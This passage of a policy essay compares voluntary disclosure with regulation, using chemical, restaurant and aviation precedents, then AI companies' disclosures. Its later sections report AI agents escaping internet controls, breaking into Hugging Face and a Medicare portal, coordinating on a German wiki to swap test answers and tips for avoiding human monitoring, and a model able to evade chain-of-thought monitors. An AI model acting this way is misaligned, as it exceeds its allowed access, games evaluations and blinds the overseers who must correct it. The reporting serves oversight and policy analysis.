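Companies may also volunteer information or safeguards to make a law seem unnecessary. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest in which the public must spend resources on political organisation to obtain regulation. Companies can prevent a campaign by voluntarily doing enough that the public no longer finds it worthwhile to organise.

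Voluntary measures that avoid a law can leave both the public and companies better off. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 3, for a net gain of 7. If companies volunteer measures worth slightly more than 7, the public does better by accepting them. The companies gain too, since they would not volunteer measures that cost them more than the law.

The public loses if it misjudges the offer. If measures that look worth 7 turn out to be worth 2, people have given up a good law for a poor substitute. This is a serious risk with AI safety, because outsiders learn about voluntary safeguards mostly from the companies that built them. Companies can also offer less when campaigning for a law costs more. If that cost rose from 3 to 8, they would need to offer only slightly more than 2. Meta's spending against candidates who favour AI regulation could have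 this effect by making a law harder to pass.

Companies behave this way only while a law remains possible. Maxwell and colleagues measured the threat of regulation by growth in conservation group membership, and found that chemical releases fell when the threat increased. If the same is true of AI, President Trump's promise never to stifle the industry weakens one of companies' main reasons to keep their voluntary commitments. Federal preemption would do the same if it displaced state laws without replacing them.

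But not every voluntary scheme prevents a law. Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may turn to voluntary agreements, a weak tool, when political opposition has already made environmental taxes impossible. The agreement may then do little, but abandoning it would not produce the tax. Critics who blame the Accord for the lack of a federal AI law would need to show that Congress would otherwise have passed one.

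Companies may also act because it is profitable. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon mentions that pollution may be a sign of wasteful production, in which case cutting it also cuts costs. AI developers have a similar motive to fix faults that annoy their customers, but a much weaker one to reduce risks to people who never use the product.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The American chemical industry started one of the best-known self-regulation programmes, Responsible Care, in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the programme a condition of membership.

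Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes", and each company chose its own target. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or, in principle, by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association didn't require outside verification and had expelled nobody for falling short.

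*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 were by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared the total with the total expected for a facility of that size in the same line of business.

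Members polluted more than similar companies from the start, and there was no sign that they improved faster after joining. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox also note that members might have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

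By 2002 the chemical industry had strengthened the programme by replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The poor results from the 1990s therefore apply to the earlier version, which had no outside checks.

That version resembles an AI safety framework whose developer sets the goals and judges its own success. The Accord is stronger in that it promises an external auditor, but it also has no penalty. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation works better when informed outsiders can impose sanctions. They point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had the backing of a government regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

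Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, so each can watch the others closely. But regulation had reduced economic competition between nuclear operators, whereas AI developers compete fiercely. Export controls give the US government a way to punish an AI company, but the Accord doesn't provide for using them when a company fails an audit.

King and Lenox could do this research only because federal law required facilities to report their toxic emissions. Without those reports, the programme's members could have cited their codes, and nobody could have compared their emissions with those of other companies. Researchers have no similar public data on AI companies' internal incidents, so a failure of the Accord might be much harder to detect.

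### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County provides a rare comparison between compulsory and voluntary disclosure of the same information. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. From 16 January 1998, county inspectors gave every restaurant they inspected a card with its hygiene grade: A for 90 or more out of 100, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79.

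Restaurants in some cities had to display the card in the window. In cities that had not yet adopted the rule, they could choose. But inspectors visited in both places and issued the same official card, so only the posting was voluntary. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 restaurants and estimated these changes from the period before the cards:

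| | Compulsory posting | Voluntary posting |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score | +4.40 points | +3.25 points |
| Revenue of A-grade restaurants | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Hospital admissions for food-borne illness | −20% | −13% |

Scores rose almost as much where posting was voluntary, which fits the theory that companies will publish their results once everyone knows they have been inspected. However, Jin and Leslie caution that most of the voluntary cities made posting compulsory within a year, so restaurants there may have started cleaning up because they expected the change.

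Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. With compulsory posting, revenue rose 5.7% at A-grade restaurants but only about 0.7% at those with a B. With voluntary posting, Jin and Leslie found no significant difference between the grades. They suggest that customers thought a missing card meant the inspector hadn't come yet, so a restaurant with a B could hide its grade by not posting its card. This is Dye's problem in practice, even though these restaurants knew their grades.

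After the cards arrived, an unusually large number of restaurants received inspection scores of exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie think inspectors probably ignored a small violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. An AI auditor whose client needs to pass would face the same temptation, and it would be stronger if the client were paying for the audit.

The fall in hospital admissions was the study's most influential result, but it may not be real. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that it did not hold up with better methods and hospital data extended to cover 1983 to 2009. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness there would have fallen in 1998 anyway. The same test showed the same apparent benefit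 in other southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed their grading. A few outbreaks account for most of the admissions, so even improved designs would struggle to detect a substantial effect.

In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but reported that the decline in hospitalizations in Los Angeles was clear only in comparison with central and northern California. It was not statistically significant in comparison with the rest of southern California. So there is fairly good evidence that posted grades affected where people ate, but weak evidence that they reduced hospitalizations.

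For AI policy, the voluntary cities are a precedent for compulsory inspection with optional publication, not for leaving both to companies. The parallel is limited because a hygiene inspector can check a kitchen against a standard list in one visit, while no agreed list exists for frontier models. Diners also have a reason to read the card, since they protect themselves by avoiding a dirty restaurant.

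### Confidential reports from pilots

American aviation has persuaded people to report their own mistakes by promising not to expose them. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA.

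The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report such errors, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts can call the reporter for details before they remove identifying information. They then alert the FAA and the airlines to urgent hazards and add many of the anonymised reports to a public database.

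People who file reports get legal protection as well as secrecy. The FAA generally cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it involves an accident or a crime. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. NASA has received around two million reports, which shows that people will report a great deal of bad news when doing so protects them. Because reporting is voluntary, the total doesn't show how common errors are or prove that the system prevented crashes.

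SB 53 already keeps incident reports confidential, and it could be extended to cover near misses, which make up much of what pilots report. A neutral body could receive these reports from engineers and share the lessons with every developer, much as NASA does with airlines. Hiding a reporter's identity would be harder than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only about five frontier developers. A technical description of an incident might easily reveal which company it came from.

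The incentives also differ, because a pilot who reports their own mistake gets personal protection, while an AI engineer would usually be reporting on an employer that might treat the report as a leak. Confidentiality also suits minor errors better than serious ones. Airlines must still report accidents to federal investigators, and the FAA can ground unsafe aircraft. NASA's confidential reporting system supplements this oversight by collecting warnings that regulators would otherwise miss.

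## What AI companies have published without being required to

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because chemical plants had to report their emissions. No law requires AI developers to publish comparable figures, so researchers have mostly scored what the companies choose to release. In a few cases, outsiders have also seen internal data and could compare it with what the companies had published.

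### Scoring the promises of 2023

By 2024, 16 companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments, with Apple the last to sign. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the companies could show that they had kept these commitments. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items taken from the original wording. A company earned a point for an item if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it met the item. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

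The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined that September averaged 45%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for every danger that the commitments list. The worst results concerned the protection of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

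A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it. Scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

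The study also can't show what difference the commitments made. A company that was already testing its models thoroughly before July 2023 would have earned the same points without signing.

### A fall in transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a broader set of 100 indicators, covering a model's training data, computing power, safety tests, customers and effects on the economy. The companies averaged 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, when the index began. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

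The drop from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies changed. The 2025 index used rewritten indicators and scored some companies, including xAI, for the first time. In 2024 the companies prepared reports for the index, often with new information, but in 2025 the researchers had to search for the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic.

But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-last. Harder questions would lower every company's score, but they wouldn't obviously push those two to the bottom.

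OpenAI did well on the White House commitments but poorly on the transparency index, probably because the two studies scored different things. A difference in researchers is unlikely to explain the gap, since Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both. A company could earn points on the White House items by offering rewards for reported flaws or joining an information-sharing forum. The transparency index also scores companies on whether they disclose the main sources of a model's training data and how many people use it, which OpenAI has stronger commercial reasons to keep secret.

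The index included five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Business buyers can insist on documentation before they sign a contract, so these companies may have customers who care about disclosure, one of the conditions in Grossman's theory.

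### Grades from a panel of experts

The third scorecard is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The grades draw on public material and information from the companies. Five of eight companies answered the institute's survey for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025).

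Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

These grades measure more than openness. A company could fully explain its plan for controlling superintelligence and still get an F because the reviewers thought the plan was bad. In the previous edition, every company received a D or an F for existential safety. The index is therefore a weak guide to openness, though expert reviewers can notice things that aren't on a checklist, such as a company dropping an old promise.

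| | White House commitments | Transparency index | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Wang and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
| Companies | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no items | 100 indicators | Expert grades in six areas |
| Evidence | Company publications up to the end of 2024 | Company reports and public information | Public material and company answers |
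| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | xAI and Midjourney, 14 out of 100 | Mistral, F |

All three scorecards depend on what companies say about themselves. A false statement can earn as much credit as a true one, and a company loses no points for hiding an alarming test result that nobody outside knows about. To judge whether a company has been candid, someone has to compare its public account with what it knew.

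### OpenAI's findings about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models, it acknowledged in its safety overview that Astra could evade the monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers rely on these monitors to catch models planning something they shouldn't. OpenAI added that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra was less likely overall to break safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

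Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, also found that Astra often recognised when it was being tested, according to Transformer. Apollo concluded that this limited the value of its own results.

SB 53 already requires some reporting at release, so the disclosure was not entirely voluntary. The admission was still awkward, because it concerned a safeguard that OpenAI relied on. Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at the company, called monitoring a core part of its strategy against misaligned models, with no good substitute, and said he was "deeply worried" by the decline.

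So a company will sometimes publish an embarrassing finding about its own safeguards. But this one probably cost OpenAI few sales, because hardly any customers choose a model for how well its developer can monitor its reasoning. Volunteering a fault that made customers leave would be more telling. Outsiders also don't know how many similar findings OpenAI has decided not to publish.

### Anthropic's risk reports

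Anthropic's record is easier to judge because METR, an evaluation group, has compared some of the company's public claims with internal evidence. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR thought the survey was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk.

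The second report followed in August and ran to 186 pages. In it Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by how much Anthropic revealed that it didn't have to, though his praise assumed that the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst (Don't Worry About the Vase, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

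METR was able to test that assumption for one important claim. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, the company plans to have much stronger protection against theft and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development, so it matters a great deal whether the speed-up is just below or just above two.

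In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that the company thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. When METR did the calculation with the private figures, one leading indicator came out at 1.97.

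The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the wrong impression. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the threshold. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

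A law against false statements would do little about a sentence like this one. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a regulator would probably have needed the private report to notice the problem. METR noticed it because Anthropic gave it both versions of the report, which counts in the company's favour.

### An assessment with most of its evidence removed

METR published its review alongside a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over about 11 weeks, METR's researchers interviewed staff and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*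 (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

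Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. His argument is reasonable, but it was also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares.

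The redactions left a disagreement that readers can't resolve. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that one unusually large training run could explain part of the jump in test scores, and that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast without it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. His check supports the result, but anyone who still agrees with Ord would need to see the redacted evidence.

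Shortly afterwards, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had crossed its threshold, judging by its current rate of progress and what it expected from its next models. Securities law punishes misleading statements in such filings, so the law may have produced more candour than the voluntary report had. But McCandlish had already promised a public analysis of where the company stood, so Anthropic might have made the admission anyway.

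Anthropic has not always used its power to redact. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but the company removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies could escape control. METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. So companies seem fairly willing to let an outsider publish a judgement about danger, but much less willing when the evidence would also show competitors how to build better models.

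### Late system cards and weaker promises

Some model and system cards have come out after the model's release or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but published its model card only in mid-April, explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August.

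Google and OpenAI both promised in 2023 to report on significant new releases, and both could argue that they had kept their word, because the commitments let each company decide which releases were significant and didn't set a deadline for reports. Customers who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks had no model card to consult, regardless of how Google labeled the release. SB 53 has since removed some of this discretion by requiring large developers to publish a report on release day.

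According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause.

OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do this only after confirming that the risks had changed, and to announce it publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others continued. Anthropic had made a similar argument to California legislators, saying that competition would tempt companies to cut back on disclosure.

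Both companies disclosed these changes, so outsiders knew about them but could do nothing in response. Under its new policy, Anthropic also replaced a promise to stop with a promise to explain itself in new risk reports. The public now knows more about the risks at Anthropic but has less assurance about what the company will do when they grow.

The Future of Life Institute records that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed their earlier bans on military use and began to seek defence partnerships.

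### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on staff willing to talk to them. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied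 that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had previously needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI gave a different account, saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that nobody had lost a job for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three fired employees had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). It declined to say much more, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

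Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI had tolerated a lot of public criticism from these people before. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi recalls Korbak posting that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. That makes it somewhat less likely that he lost his job over open criticism alone. But OpenAI hasn't described any violation in enough detail for anyone to check. METR declined to comment.

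The firings may damage outside evaluation regardless of who is right. Engineers at OpenAI now know that a colleague whose job was to talk to METR says he was fired over how he did it. They don't know what he is supposed to have done wrong, so the safe response is to share less. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers warned OpenAI's safety leaders in a letter that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. OpenAI could limit the effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

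The law gives these employees little help. SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't extend to reports made to a private evaluator such as METR.

OpenAI says it agrees with the recommendations in the letter. Sam Altman had promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators more access, and the company said in its statement on the firings that it was finalising contracts with them (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Those contracts will show OpenAI's intentions better than either side's account of the firings, especially if they specify which staff the evaluators may question and who controls publication.

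### What companies volunteer and what they hold back

Companies readily describe what their models can do, list the uses they prohibit and summarize their safety test results. They disclose much less about how they ran the tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't rule out that a model was trained on the answers.

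Training data, computing power and how people use the models are the most secret subjects in the index. Companies may stay silent because the figures could help rivals and a list of training sources could help copyright holders sue. These reasons are more plausible than Dye's explanation, that outsiders don't know whether a company has the information, because outsiders know that OpenAI knows how much computing power it used. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to lead companies to disclose more about many of these subjects.

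Dye's explanation fits safety faults much better. Nobody outside Anthropic could have known about the gap in its classifiers, and outsiders would have struggled to find out whether Astra could evade OpenAI's own monitors. The companies disclosed this information anyway, which is hard to explain if companies care only about sales. Both companies employ many people who worry about AI risk, and both want a reputation for taking it seriously. But those motives vary between companies, as xAI's scores suggest, and they can weaken when a disclosure threatens a launch or a lead over competitors.

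Evidence is scarcest for models that companies use only internally. METR's work at Anthropic is the best public source on how such models speed up research, but it also has the company's heaviest known redactions.

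## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026: a test of voluntary reporting

In the summer of 2026, outsiders learned about several failures at OpenAI that no scorecard would have revealed. The company's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into a software company's servers, took over a German website and got into an Australian government portal. Victims, researchers and a parliamentary inquiry have since provided enough dates to compare when OpenAI learned of each incident with when it told anyone.

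These dates show two delays: the time a company takes to notice what its agents have done, and the time it then takes to tell somebody. A reporting duty directly shortens only the second, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking exercises, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and shared what they learned with one another. They broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

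Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, on 16 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July, staff connected it to the intrusion on 20 July, and the company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. A disclosure law could hardly have made OpenAI report faster once it knew. A European Commission official said that OpenAI had also informed the Commission before the incident became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

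The more serious failure came earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident. But the people handling it didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, so they repaired the service and the tests resumed.

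OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Requiring companies to report break-ins would not have led OpenAI to run the monitors, but requiring them to monitor internal tests could have. Requiring them to report near misses might also have helped, if it had made someone assess what the team saw in May.

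On 26 August OpenAI published a full technical report, and the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation the same day. This was a lot of information for a company to volunteer about such an embarrassing event. But *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation. The three investigators got a few days at OpenAI's offices and could examine roughly the week of the breach. Their remit excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that evaluation groups have to weigh how hard they press a company against the risk of losing access to it.

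### The German wiki

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the ten years before the spring of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). That spring, AI agents made roughly 15,000 more, using its pages to swap answers to the tests they were taking and advice on avoiding human monitoring. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups.

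The agents first managed to write to the site on 24 May. On 21 June someone began browsing it from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco, and the editing stopped the next day. Other accounts of the same research date the activity from 11 May to 2 July. The public heard nothing until 4 September, when four independent researchers published a report. They had found the pages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. Their sources also said that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The next day it acknowledged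 that it had not disclosed the episode.

How long OpenAI knew about its agents' activity before acknowledging it depends on who visited the site on 21 June and what they understood. The delay was 76 days if the visitors were employees who recognised the agents as OpenAI's, or a few weeks if the company worked this out only in August. The editing stopped abruptly, which makes the longer delay more plausible, although an engineer could have stopped a faulty run without telling anyone senior.

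OpenAI had meanwhile disclosed, in its account of 26 August, that agents in training had occasionally found unauthorised ways to work together, often after one left a note in an outside system. It gave a hypothetical example and named no website. Researchers could learn about the behaviour from this passage, but the wiki's moderator couldn't have used it to find out who had been filling the site.

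Two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

A European Commission spokesman confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki but wouldn't say when the report had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The date matters because a report filed before 4 September would mean that OpenAI told a regulator with legal powers what it had withheld from two legislators who could only ask. If OpenAI filed it afterwards, press coverage had already forced the company to act.

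The researchers soon added ten more sites to their report, and volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14, though they couldn't link most of the new ones to any company. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) noted on 10 September that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia) an unreleased OpenAI model was researching spending on medicines. It tried and failed to access non-public data at one government institute, then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. It got past that site's restrictions and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records.

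Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked only once a day. They noticed it about 36 hours later, on 11 September, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at the United Nations in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long to inform the government", according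 to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

OpenAI published an apology on 29 September, telling Australians that it was "sorry and working to do better in the future" (Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026)). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the organisations involved. Waiting for more facts is reasonable before a public statement, which may be wrong or may alert other attackers. But it was a poor reason to delay telling Services Australia, the victim, which could have checked its own records and started repairs with very little information. Kwon conceded the point, saying that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

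He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). This is the best evidence for voluntary reporting in the affair. OpenAI had searched for old incidents, found one that no outsider had noticed, and reported it. It said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the search and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

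A duty to report every break-in a company finds could discourage such searches if the company has no duty to look, because it can reduce its legal exposure by looking less. Requiring companies to publish test results without requiring them to test creates the same problem.

### How much of the delay a duty could remove

The table shows the two delays separately. The Hugging Face delay runs from 11 July, when the agents first ran their own commands on the company's servers.

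| Incident | OpenAI noticed | OpenAI told someone | Delay in noticing | Delay in telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July, the victim and the public | 9 days | 1 day |
| German wiki | Between 21 June and August | 5 September, the public; date of the report to the EU unknown | At least 4 weeks | Between a few weeks and 76 days |
| Medicare portal | By 12 August | 10 September, the victim | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days |

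In the Medicare case, OpenAI was unaware of the breach for about two-thirds of the 84 days. If California's 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before the actual email. New York's 72-hour limit would have made it due on 15 August, still 58 days after the access.

So a deadline would have helped, but faster detection could have helped more. A company can detect problems sooner by monitoring its agents while they work instead of searching the records months later. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or evaluations. It also expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI set these rules itself and could relax them.

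### OpenAI's reporting framework

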